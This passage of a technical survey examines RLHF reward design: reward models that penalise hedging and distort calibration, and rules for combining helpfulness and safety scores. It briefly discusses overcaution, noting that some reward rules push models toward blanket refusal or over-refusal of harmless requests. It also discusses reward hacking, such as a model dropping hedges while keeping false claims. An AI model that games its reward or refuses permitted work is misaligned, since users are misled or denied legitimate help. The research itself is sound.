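| Standard PPO | 76.4% | 17.3 | 0.58 |
| Standard PPO, with some requests asking for confidence | 77.5% | 22.2 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 12.1 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 4.6 | 0.58 |

In the third row, the original reward model scored answers that included a confidence figure, so its bias could affect those figures during training. Calibration error rose by five points compared with standard PPO, and stated confidence became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that the trained model picks up the reward model's bias. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the same change raised calibration error from 42.5 to 54.8.

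When Llama 3 and Mistral 7B answered directly, both corrections reduced calibration error on all six tests compared with standard PPO. They also did little damage to general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, Llama 3 scored 8.00 with standard PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C.

But the last column of the table hardly improved. PPO-C cut the calibration error on CommonsenseQA by almost three-quarters, but the model's confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. PPO-C seems to have made the model less confident in all its answers. That is an improvement if the model was overconfident, but it does little to help the reader decide which answers to check. On TruthfulQA, PPO-C also reduced calibration error, yet the model gave wrong answers with slightly higher confidence than right ones.

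Neither correction uses information about whether an answer is true. PPO-M treats the annotators' chosen answer as the one that deserves confidence, and PPO-C treats an answer with an above-average score the same way. If annotators chose an answer because its authoritative tone hid an error, as Hosking's results suggest they often would, both methods would teach the model to be confident in it.

### How far the trained models' wording tracks their certainty

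Other, less direct comparisons of language models also fit the idea that training on human preferences reduces hedging. Zhou and colleagues asked several GPT and Llama 2 models to say how certain they were of their answers. Models that had been through RLHF used emphatic phrases more often than hedges, while those at earlier stages of training used hedges more often. This fits the reward scores, since a model that has to express its certainty scores higher with an emphatic phrase (0.82) than with a hedge (−1.86), though a plain statement would score higher than either.

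Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, wrote more assertively than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. They call this finding preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways. The result still shows that an answer can earn a good rating without being as assertive as Llama 2's.

Leng's results only partly support the common claim that RLHF makes models overconfident. After RLHF, the models' stated confidence clustered near the top of the scale. But when Llama 3 answered directly, standard PPO reduced its calibration error on four of the six tests, while Mistral's increased on five. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3's accuracy rose by nearly five points, which probably explains the improvement there, since its stated confidence stayed just as high.

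In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) looked at whether a model's wording reflects how certain it is. They had GPT-4 judge political claims from LIAR, a collection of 12,800 statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. For each claim, GPT-4 gave a verdict, an explanation and an uncertainty score, which they adjusted using a separate set of claims with known ratings. To measure how assertive the explanations were, they trained another model on human ratings of assertiveness.

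The correlation between certainty and assertiveness was only 0.3, and GPT-4 often wrote firm explanations for verdicts it had marked as uncertain. The paper calls the adjusted score "internal certainty", but the score starts from a number that GPT-4 writes when asked. GPT-4 could therefore report at least some of its uncertainty, but often left it out of its explanations.

In a follow-up survey, 467 people in the United States rated the assertiveness of the explanations. The correlation between certainty and the researchers' automatic measure of assertiveness fell to 0.054, and the correlation between certainty and people's own ratings was 0.145. These figures overstate the problem, because the researchers had written a more assertive and a less assertive version of each explanation without changing the certainty of the verdict, which weakens the correlation by design. For the middle level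 of assertiveness, which corresponds to the original explanations, the correlations were 0.14 and 0.19, which are still low, and neither was statistically significant.

Ghafouri and colleagues didn't examine a reward model, so their results can't show what caused the mismatch. But a reward that penalizes hedges whether or not the model has reason for doubt would produce this kind of mismatch.

### When a penalty on hedging is deserved

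An annotator can reasonably mark down a hedge that the model adds to every answer, whether or not it is needed, so not every penalty on hedging is a bias.

Hedged answers are also more likely to be wrong. In Zhou's tests, models were right 32% of the time when they hedged and 53% when they used an emphatic phrase. An annotator who can't check the facts therefore has some reason to prefer the confident answer. But a reward model that learns from this preference penalises the hedge rather than the error, so a language model can avoid the penalty by deleting "I'm not sure" and keeping the false claim.

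Another of Zhou's experiments can be used to estimate how much good hedging helps. Participants saw 50 questions about obscure capitals, each with an answer from an AI system, and half of the answers were wrong. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking it up. Someone who couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would average zero with any strategy. If every wrong answer had a hedge and no right answer did, a participant could average half a point per question by relying only on the unhedged answers.

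When emphatic phrases went only with right answers and hedges only with wrong ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. In another version, the system hedged on five right answers among the first 20 questions. Accuracy was 66% in that phase and recovered to 98% once the hedges were accurate again. When the system was instead emphatic about five wrong answers, accuracy was higher at first, at 76%, but recovered only to 86%.

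Each version had only 25 participants, and the researchers excluded the worst-performing fifth to screen out people who weren't trying, which probably makes the results look better than they should. Real hedges are also much less reliable than those in the first version. Still, the experiment shows that hedges can help or harm depending on which answers they are attached to, so no fixed penalty or bonus for hedging can be right.

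A better test would use questions with known answers and four replies to each: true and plain, true and hedged, false and plain, false and hedged. If the reward model penalizes only useless hedging, a hedge should lower the score of a true answer and raise the score of a false one, whereas a model biased against hedging will lower both. Leng's experiment comes closest to this test, and it showed bias, at least for numerical confidence. Testing ordinary hedges would be easy and worth doing on current reward models, since the ones discussed here date from 2024 or earlier.

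Showing some annotators the correct answers would also help identify the cause. If they then stopped marking down hedges on false claims, they had been missing the errors, and better fact-checking should reduce the problem. If they still marked those hedges down, they dislike hedging itself, and better fact-checking won't be enough.

A reward model given only the request and one answer couldn't score a hedge correctly, even if it could judge every factual claim accurately. The correct score also depends on how often the model being trained gets that kind of question wrong.

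Replacing annotators with a rubric doesn't remove this problem. A developer might add a rule against disclaimers to get rid of boilerplate, which would probably improve the answer to the paracetamol question. But a grader applying the rule to the text alone would penalise a hedge just as much when it was attached to a figure the model had mostly guessed.

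## How can separate scores be combined into one reward?

Developers can score each objective separately and choose a rule for combining the scores, rather than let the mix of comparisons settle the balance. Separate questions also seem easier for annotators. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Agreement between workers was 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when other workers gave a single overall preference.

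Four rules are used to combine the scores: a weighted sum, a switch, a product and a limit. They can favour quite different answers. Suppose someone asks how to open a lock without its key, and the model has four possible answers. The full answer gives step-by-step instructions. General guidance explains how such locks work and what a locksmith will need to see. The other two are a refusal that suggests alternatives and a flat refusal. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1. The safety score covers only caution about harm, because caution about error would need its own score.

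| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum, equal weights | Product | Switch, prompt not flagged | Switch, prompt flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

### The weighted sum

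With w as the weight of helpfulness, the weighted sum is

reward = w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × safety

Replacing general guidance with the full answer raises helpfulness by 0.3 and lowers safety by 0.6. This increases the combined reward only if helpfulness has more than twice the weight of safety, which means w is above about 0.67. Replacing guidance with the refusal that offers alternatives raises safety by 0.1 and lowers helpfulness by 0.25, which increases the reward only if w is below about 0.29. Between these two values, guidance has the highest reward. The flat refusal never has the highest reward if helpfulness has any weight, because the other refusal is just as safe and more helpful.

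The weighted sum is easy to understand and adjust, but it lets a high score on one objective make up for a terrible score on another. A small change in w can also change which answer scores higher. Guidance is ahead by 0.006 at w = 0.66, but the full answer is ahead by 0.003 at w = 0.67. A developer who sets w near this point has little control over which answer training will favour, especially as the effective weight may differ from the stated one.

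### The switch in Llama 2

Meta avoided adding the two scores when it trained its Llama 2 chat models. It had one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, and it tagged the prompts in its data that might draw out an unsafe answer. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the technical report on the models, the rule was

reward = safety score, if the prompt is flagged or the safety score is below 0.15

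reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

Meta then rescaled the combined reward to keep it in proportion to the penalty for moving away from the starting model and to stabilize training.

If nobody has flagged the question about the lock, all four answers clear the threshold of 0.15, so only helpfulness counts and the full answer scores highest. If the prompt is flagged, only safety counts. The two refusals then tie at 1.0, so the reward doesn't favor the one that offers alternatives. General guidance comes third, however useful it is. Switching between the two scores therefore encourages blanket refusal on flagged prompts and carelessness on the rest, and a flagging mistake means the wrong score is used.

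The threshold is meant to catch unsafe answers to prompts that nobody flagged. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below it were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of the unsafe answers. If it catches a similar share on unflagged prompts, almost half of the unsafe answers there receive their full helpfulness score.

The switch also puts two different kinds of score on one scale. On an unflagged prompt, an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while a flat refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.10 gets 0.10, so the formula ranks the unsafe answer higher. If the unsafe answer's safety score were 0.16 instead, the gap would widen, because the answer would then get its helpfulness score, which might be 0.9. Small errors by the safety model near the threshold can therefore change the reward a lot.

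### The product

Multiplying the scores makes each objective count for more when the other is high:

reward = helpfulness × safety

In the example, general guidance has the highest reward, at 0.54, compared with 0.35 for the next best answer. The full answer gets only 0.27 because its low safety score cuts its reward by 70%. When scores are multiplied, the same improvement raises the reward by a larger percentage if the score starts low. Raising safety by 0.1 increases the reward by a third if safety was 0.3, but by only a ninth if it was 0.9.

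Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) make a theoretical case for multiplying scores in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They want an answer to be good on every objective at once. If each score is the probability that people would judge the answer good on that objective, and the judgements are independent for any given answer, then the product is the probability that it is good on all of them. They compare an answer with a 90% chance of being good on each of two objectives with one that has chances of 45% and 99%. Adding the raw Bradley–Terry scores gives both answers the same total, but multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 for the balanced answer and 0.45 for the uneven one.

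Multiplying the scores causes a problem when one of them is zero. Suppose a request allows no safe help and the grader gives every refusal 0 for helpfulness. A refusal then gets a reward of 0, the same as a fully harmful answer with a safety score of 0, so training can't favor either response. OpenAI multiplies the scores in the safe-completion training described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), but it also gives credit for indirect help, so a refusal that points the user somewhere useful can get a reward above zero.

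A product also requires scores with a meaningful zero. Bradley–Terry scores include an arbitrary constant, which doesn't affect how a weighted sum ranks answers but can change how a product ranks them. Adding 1 to every safety score in the example changes the products to 1.17 for the full answer and 1.14 for guidance, so the full answer wins even though no safety comparison has changed. Llama 2's threshold and any fixed limit on harm have the same problem.

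Wang and colleagues solve this by scoring each answer against a reference answer to the same request. For harmlessness, the reference is a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sample 64 answers from the starting model and take the score that 85% of them fall below. The formula for each objective is then

transformed score = log σ(score − reference score)

where σ is the logistic function. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, adding up these transformed scores has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities. In their experiments, models trained this way improved more on helpfulness and harmlessness together, according to a separate evaluator model, than models trained on the sum of the raw scores. The raw sum usually lost ground on one of the two objectives.

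### An answer that no weighted sum selects

A fifth answer might be partial, naming the tools but leaving out the technique, with a helpfulness score of 0.7 and a safety score of 0.6. No other answer beats it on both scores, because the full answer is less safe and the others are less helpful. A developer could reasonably want this partial answer, but no choice of w gives it the highest combined score.

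To see why, imagine a model that gives the full answer a third of the time and general guidance the rest of the time. Its average helpfulness is 0.7, the same as the partial answer's, but its average safety is 0.7 instead of 0.6, so its weighted sum is higher whenever safety has any weight. That sum is an average of the weighted sums for the full answer and general guidance, so at least one of them must score at least as high as the average, and therefore higher than the partial answer. If safety has no weight, the full answer scores highest. The partial answer comes closest at w = 0.67, where it scores 0.03 less than both the full answer and general guidance.

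The answers that no other answer beats on every score form the Pareto front. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains the problem using a plot of the two scores. Choosing a weight sets the slope of a straight line, and the answer with the highest weighted total is the last one the line touches as it moves outwards. Where the front curves inwards, the last answer touched is always to one side of the dent, so no weight selects the answers inside it.

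Whether this loss matters depends on what the developer cares about. If only the averages matter, the mixture is better than the partial answer, so the weighted sum loses nothing useful. If each dangerous answer does damage by itself, giving full instructions to every third person isn't equivalent to giving everyone a partial answer. The paper treats the missing solutions as a defect of weighted sums in general, which is too strong for a language model, since it can mix its answers. But for caution about harm, it is usually more sensible to count each dangerous answer separately, because a safe answer to one person does nothing for someone harmed by a dangerous answer to another.

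A limit on each answer does select the partial one. If safety must be at least 0.5, the full answer is excluded and the partial answer is the most helpful of those that remain. But safety above 0.5 earns no extra reward, which encourages answers that barely meet the limit. For example, an answer with helpfulness of 0.69 and perfect safety would lose to the partial answer by 0.01.

### A limit on average harm

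Dai and colleagues built their method around such a limit. They trained a reward model for helpfulness and a second model, the cost model, for harm, where a higher cost means a more harmful answer. Both learned from preference pairs. But the limit needs a meaningful zero, which pairs alone can't supply, so crowdworkers also labelled each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to financial crime. For each labelled answer, the cost model's loss includes an extra term:

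−log σ(cost) for a harmful answer, −log σ(−cost) for a safe one

This pushes harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it.

The researchers first wrote the aim as a limit on every answer, with no cost above zero. They judged this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and replaced it with a limit on the average:

maximise average helpfulness, subject to average cost ≤ limit

To solve this, they used a Lagrange multiplier λ, a price on harm that rises when the limit is broken and falls when there is room to spare. At each moment, training maximises

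helpfulness − λ × cost

with everything divided by 1 + λ to keep the size of the updates steady. This is a weighted sum in which helpfulness has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and harm the rest. The difference is that the training process sets the weight. After each step, λ changes according to

ln(new λ) = ln(λ) + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

where α controls the speed. With λ at 1 and α at 0.04, as in the third round of training, an average cost 2 points over the limit raises λ by about 8%, and one 2 points under lowers it by about 8%. Working with the logarithm keeps λ above zero. The developer no longer has to choose an exchange rate between helpfulness and safety, only how much harm to tolerate.

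Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Alpaca for three rounds, with a limit of 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. To meet a limit of −3, the model's average score had to be well inside the safe region. On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers labelled 53% of the original model's answers harmful and 2.5% of the final model's. Human evaluators also rated the final model much more helpful. Each round also added new data and new adversarial prompts, so the improvement wasn't all due to the limit.

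The researchers compared the adjustable multiplier, λ, with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still fell short of the adjustable multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. This is decent evidence for adjusting the weight during training, though it isn't clear why it helps. If λ settles at one value, training with that weight from the start should in theory give much the same result. The benefit could come from changing the weight during training, or the best fixed weight might lie between 1 and 2, a range the researchers didn't test.

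### What an average limit permits

In the example, a limit on average cost never selects the partial answer. Cost here is 0.5 minus safety, so the limit is zero. When λ is 0.4, the full answer has the highest combined score, but its safety of 0.3 breaks the limit, so λ rises. When λ is 0.6, general guidance scores highest and its safety is above 0.5, so λ falls. λ balances at 0.5, where these two answers tie and the partial answer scores lower than both. The best solution on average gives the full answer two-thirds of the time and general guidance one-third, for an average helpfulness of 0.8 and an average safety of exactly 0.5, even though two out of three answers individually break the limit.

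The same thing can happen across requests, when an extremely safe answer to one person offsets a harmful answer to another. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, the answers to two requests have costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies the limit even though one answer is unsafe. To test this in practice, they took a model whose average cost was already under the limit but whose answers were unsafe nearly half the time. Further training with the average limit didn't make it safer.

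Their alternative, RePO, counts only the part of each cost above zero:

penalty = λ × max(cost, 0)

The safe answer in their example now contributes 0 instead of −10, so it can't offset anything. Training considers only helpfulness for safe answers and weighs helpfulness against harm for unsafe ones. Here λ grows, up to a ceiling, whenever a batch contains an unsafe answer, and it never falls. For the lock question, the full answer falls 0.2 short of the required safety, so its reward is 0.9 − 0.2λ. The partial answer has no penalty and a reward of 0.7, which is higher once λ exceeds 1.

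Peng and colleagues compared the two methods on Alpaca and Llama 3.2 3B. The cost scores come from the cost model that Dai's team released.

| Model | Average cost | Answers within the limit | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B, before training | 6.24 | 44.0% | |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −0.71 |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 7.51 | 41.6% | |
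| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | −1.20 |
| RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | +0.16 |

Safe RLHF brought both average costs far below zero, yet nearly a quarter of the smaller model's answers still exceeded the limit. RePO did better on every measure in the table. It also reached a lower average cost, especially with Llama, so a stricter average limit might have produced some of the improvement.

RePO was trained against the same cost model that scored these answers, which makes the percentages look better than they should. GPT-4 judged answers to a mostly different set of prompts and rated 72% of the RePO-trained Alpaca's answers safe, compared with 51% for Safe RLHF. For Llama, the figures were 69% and 46%. RePO still leads, but both methods leave many answers unsafe.

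False alarms also do more harm when the limit applies to each answer. In Dai's second and third rounds, the cost models gave about 15% of test answers a score with the wrong sign. An average limit can still be met when some harmless answers get high cost scores, whereas RePO penalises every such answer, with a weight that never decreases. This could lead to over-refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous, which the table wouldn't show.

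Other researchers have tried to make the limit more dependable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will stay within its limit, and requires the model to do so with high statistical confidence. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates an answer. Any such guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, so it covers real harm only to the extent that the scores reflect it.

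### Bending the scores before adding them

RePO's penalty is flat on the safe side of the limit and steep on the other. A gentler version of the same idea keeps some reward for extra safety but makes it shrink as safety improves. Economists use curves of this shape for the value of goods: the first loaf of bread matters enormously to a starving person, and the hundredth hardly at all. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, apply such a curve to a reward model's score before adding it to the others. In the version that worked best for them, the transformed score is

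ln(score − τ + 1), if the score is above τ

β × (score − τ), if the score is τ or lower

The threshold τ marks a satisfactory score, and β sets how steep the loss is below it. A third parameter, γ, controls how quickly the curve flattens above the threshold. The curve there is logarithmic when γ = 1 and a straight line when γ = 0.

We can illustrate the curve's effect on the lock question by applying it to safety, with τ at 0.5 and β at 5, and adding 0.3 times the result to helpfulness. These settings are invented, like the scores.

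| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Transformed safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.9 | 0.3 | −1.00 | 0.60 |
| Partial answer | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

The partial answer gets the highest reward. The steep part of the curve rules out the full answer. General guidance is safer than the partial answer, but on the shallow part of the curve the extra safety adds less to the reward than the lost helpfulness takes away. With the original safety scores and the same weight of 0.3, the full answer would get the highest reward, 0.99.

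A product can also favor the partial answer, because maximizing a product is the same as maximizing a sum of logarithms, and logarithms flatten out too. Raising helpfulness to the power 0.73 and safety to the power 0.27 before multiplying puts the partial answer just ahead. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about log-products in general, but it also reports that one non-linear rule made training updates too noisy for PPO's built-in safeguard against large steps to control.

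Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested their curve on Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, using two reward models of the same size trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They transformed only the harmlessness score, with τ at 0 and β at 2, and compared the resulting model with one trained on the plain sum of the two scores. A larger Gemma model rated the new model's answers as more harmless in 75% of cases and more helpful in 52%.

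Both percentages leave out ties. In a workshop version of the paper, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) report that 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, so the new model won about 34% of all harmlessness comparisons and lost about 11%. That is still a clear improvement, and helpfulness was roughly unchanged.

They then switched off one part of the curve at a time. The table shows how often the new model beat the plain sum, again excluding ties, and what share of the harmlessness comparisons were ties.

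| Version | Wins on harmlessness | Ties on harmlessness | Wins on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full curve | 75% | 55% | 52% |
| No extra penalty for low scores | 88% | 82% | 7% |
| No flattening of high scores | 65% | 52% | 60% |

The flattening seems to trade some helpfulness for harmlessness, since removing it moved the two win rates in opposite directions. When the extra penalty was removed, the model began to dodge questions and lost almost every decided comparison on helpfulness. This is surprising, because penalizing low harmlessness scores less should, if anything, weaken the pressure to dodge. The paper doesn't explain the result, though it acknowledges that the method is sensitive to its settings. This mismatch suggests that something else in training had a large influence, so the differences between these versions may not recur in another run.

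The plain sum was also a weak baseline. The model trained with it answered a question about surge protectors with a disclaimer that it was not a doctor, and it added smiley faces and "I hope this helps!" to its replies. The sum gave the two scores equal weight, so the comparison doesn't show whether a better-chosen weight would have done as well as the curve. With β at 2, the loss below the threshold is only twice as steep as before. A helpful enough answer can still make up for any amount of harm, although Maura-Rivero and colleagues justify the curve by the need to prevent this.

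Other experiments do support flattening high scores. Wang and colleagues calculate that, under the raw Bradley–Terry scores, moving from an answer that beats the reference 99% of the time to one that beats it 99.9% of the time can make the better answer ten times as likely relative to the other. People would hardly notice the difference between the two answers, and a reward model probably can't measure it. Their log-sigmoid curve reduces the factor to 1.01. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that lowering the ceiling on the reward reduced the reward model's scores, but evaluators preferred the trained model's answers more often. Curves with a fast initial rise and a gradual levelling off worked better than one that started slowly and levelled off abruptly.

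The effect of all these curves depends on where they bend. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use one threshold for every request, which they consider an advantage over calculating a reference for each. But their harmlessness scores come from preference pairs, so a score of 0 doesn't mean the same thing for every request. If the bend is too low, the extra penalty misses harmful answers. If it is too high, acceptable answers are also penalized steeply, and the trained model can avoid the penalty by refusing.

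## Where do the weights come from, and can they change from prompt to prompt?

Most rules for combining scores include a number that has to be set, such as the weight w in a weighted sum. Developers have set it by searching for the value that does best on a benchmark, by training a small network to compute it from the prompt, and by calculating it from the ratings themselves. They have also written it into rubrics or let the user choose it.

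Some weights reflect how much a person values an objective, while others measure how well the objective's score predicts what annotators choose. A score for tone might predict choices very well even if the developer cares little about tone. Most automatic methods find predictive weights.

### Weights found by search

HelpSteer2 (2024), a dataset from NVIDIA, contains about 20,000 answers that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model learns to predict all five ratings, and a weighted sum turns them into one score. Verbosity has a negative weight, so the wordier of two answers with otherwise equal ratings scores lower.

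The negative weight makes sense because annotators often mistake length for quality, so the other ratings already include some credit for length. Suppose, for illustration, that helpfulness has a weight of 1 and verbosity a weight of −0.5. An extra paragraph that raises the verbosity rating by one point then increases the overall score only if it adds enough useful detail to raise the helpfulness rating by more than half a point.

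None of the five attributes covers harm or whether the model had reason to doubt its answer. A hedge adds words, so it may lower the sum even when the doubt is justified.

*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the HelpSteer researchers found these weights by searching for the best combination on the benchmark dataset itself. The weights therefore don't record anyone's view of what matters, and the benchmark is no longer an independent test of them. A benchmark with a different mix of requests might have favoured different weights.

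### A gate that reads the prompt

A single set of weights treats a request for a poem like a question about a drug dose. ArmoRM (2024), an open reward model, computes new weights for each prompt in three steps:

1. A language model reads the prompt and the answer, and a linear layer turns its internal state into one score per attribute.
2. A small network called the gate takes the model's representation of the prompt alone and produces one weight per attribute. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.
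3. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores.

The developers first fitted the attribute scores to ratings. They then froze the scoring part of the model and trained the gate on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training used about 585,000 rated samples for the scores and a million preference pairs for the gate. The gate can't give verbosity a negative weight, so ArmoRM subtracts the part of each attribute score that varies with verbosity before the gate weights the scores.

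Suppose that, for the lock question, a gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 if the person says they are locked out of their own flat, and 0.2 if they mention a neighbour's. With the component scores used earlier, the full instructions score 0.78 in the first case and general guidance scores 0.66. In the second case, the instructions score only 0.42, guidance scores 0.84, and the refusal with alternatives scores highest at 0.87.

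This is a softer version of Llama 2's switch between two reward models, and it can fail in a similar way. If someone describes the neighbour's flat as their own, the gate will weight helpfulness heavily. All answers to a prompt share the same weights, so within each prompt the reward is still an ordinary weighted sum, which can't select the partial answer to the lock question.

A developer can print the gate's weights for any prompt, which isn't possible with a single score learned from preference pairs. But the weights come from annotators' choices, so the gate could learn to give safety scores more weight for medical questions without anyone deciding that it should.

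### Weights calculated from the ratings

Li and colleagues' method, ENCORE, finds its weights without extra training. They started with 100 safety rules, such as not stereotyping people by race or gender, and picked ten with GPT-4's help. Llama 3 70B then rated both answers in about 70,000 preference pairs against each rule.

For each rule, they calculated how often it rated the annotators' preferred answer higher. They also calculated the entropy of its ratings, which is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if the rule uses all ratings equally often. Rules with higher entropy predicted the annotators' choices less well. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on Anthropic's data, −0.96 on another set of safety comparisons called PKU-SafeRLHF, and −0.93 on the two combined.

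ENCORE therefore lowers the weight of high-entropy rules:

weight of rule k = e^(−H(k)/τ) / (sum of e^(−H(j)/τ) over all rules j)

where H is a rule's entropy and τ, set to 2, controls how strong the penalty is. A very large τ makes all the weights equal, while a τ close to zero leaves only the rules with the lowest entropy. If a rule spreads its ratings evenly over five levels, its entropy is about 1.61, and it gets about 45% of the weight of a rule that always gives the same rating.

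Entropy measures how spread out a rule's ratings are, not how often they are wrong. A rule that always gives the same rating therefore gets the largest possible weight, even though it can't show which of two answers is better. Meanwhile, a rule could use all five levels equally and still rate the better answer higher every time.

The paper's theorem doesn't close this gap. It shows that training would give almost no weight to a rule that rates correct answers no higher than incorrect ones, but it assumes without proof that such a rule has maximum entropy. The case for ENCORE therefore depends on the correlations, each of which comes from only ten rules, although the pattern also held when a smaller model did the rating.

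The table shows the percentage of pairs in the safety part of RewardBench that are ranked correctly under different ways of weighting the same ten scores. The first row is a reward model with one score, trained on preference pairs from the same starting point.

| Weights | All safety tests | Do Not Answer | Innocent questions (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one score) | 82.7 | 80.8 | 60.0 |
| Random | 84.2 | 81.6 | 65.3 |
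| Equal | 85.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Learned gate | 86.0 | 77.2 | 73.6 |
| ENCORE | 88.5 | 91.9 | 72.4 |

ENCORE's three-point lead over equal weights comes mostly from Do Not Answer, a set of requests that a model should refuse. On innocent questions, it beat equal weights by two points but scored slightly below the gate. All the weighted versions score 97% or more on the other three tests, so those tests hardly separate the methods. The gate beat equal weights by only half a point overall, so computing new weights for each prompt achieved little here. With another starting model, equal weights did worse than random ones, and ENCORE beat both.

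ENCORE's weights reflect how reliably a grader seems to apply each rule. A rule about a rare but catastrophic harm could matter more than all the others, yet ENCORE would give it less weight if it were hard to apply. A developer who cares about that harm should improve how the grader applies the rule before reducing the rule's influence.

### Points in a rubric

Rubric points are usually meant to show how important each criterion is. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question and label every criterion. They gave each label a fixed weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria in the rubric.

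Here is an invented rubric for the paracetamol question, with two answers. The plain answer gives only the correct figure. The other includes sensible advice but gives a dangerously wrong figure of 8 grams.

| Criterion | Weight | Plain and correct | Wrong figure with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the limit as 4 grams in 24 hours | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Warns against combining products with paracetamol | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
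| Mentions the instructions on the packet | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Avoids suggesting a double dose after a missed one | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| Reward | | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The important and optional criteria together carry as much weight as the essential one, so the two answers tie. Calling a criterion essential doesn't make it a requirement unless the rubric also gives it a much larger weight or caps the reward for answers that fail it.

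Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving a judge model the whole rubric, including the labels, and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. This method did best overall, and they describe fixed weights as harder to tune and sometimes brittle. But the criteria are then weighed against each other inside the judge model, where the developer can't read how much each one counts.

In another test, they removed parts of the rubric and measured the trained model on 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The model scored 37.2% with full rubrics, 38.8% without the importance labels, and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. A generic rubric used for every question also did worse than rubrics for individual questions. The choice of criteria therefore seems to matter more than the exact points, at least for average scores, which reveal little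 about a rare criterion whose failure could injure someone.

A criterion's points also have no effect when every answer to a prompt gets the same verdict on it, so its effective weight for that prompt is zero. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found that this was true of 52% to 81% of criteria within a group of answers, depending on the data and the model.

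Their alternative treats a rubric like an exam. Item response theory, which test designers use to compare exam questions, gives each question a difficulty and a discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. In the rubric version, the chance that an answer meets a criterion is

P(met) = Φ(a × (z − b))

where z is the answer's overall quality, b is the criterion's difficulty, a is its discrimination, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and keeps learning from new verdicts during training. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts on an answer, combined with a prior assumption that quality is usually near zero.

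Suppose three equally discriminating criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 and are worth a point each. One answer meets the two easier criteria and another meets the two harder ones, so they tie on points. With a discrimination of 1 and a standard normal prior, the estimated quality is about 0.34 for the answer that meets the easier criteria and 0.25 for the other. Meeting a hard criterion while failing an easy one is unlikely at any level of quality, so the estimate stays closer to zero. A criterion therefore no longer adds a fixed amount, because its effect depends on the other verdicts.

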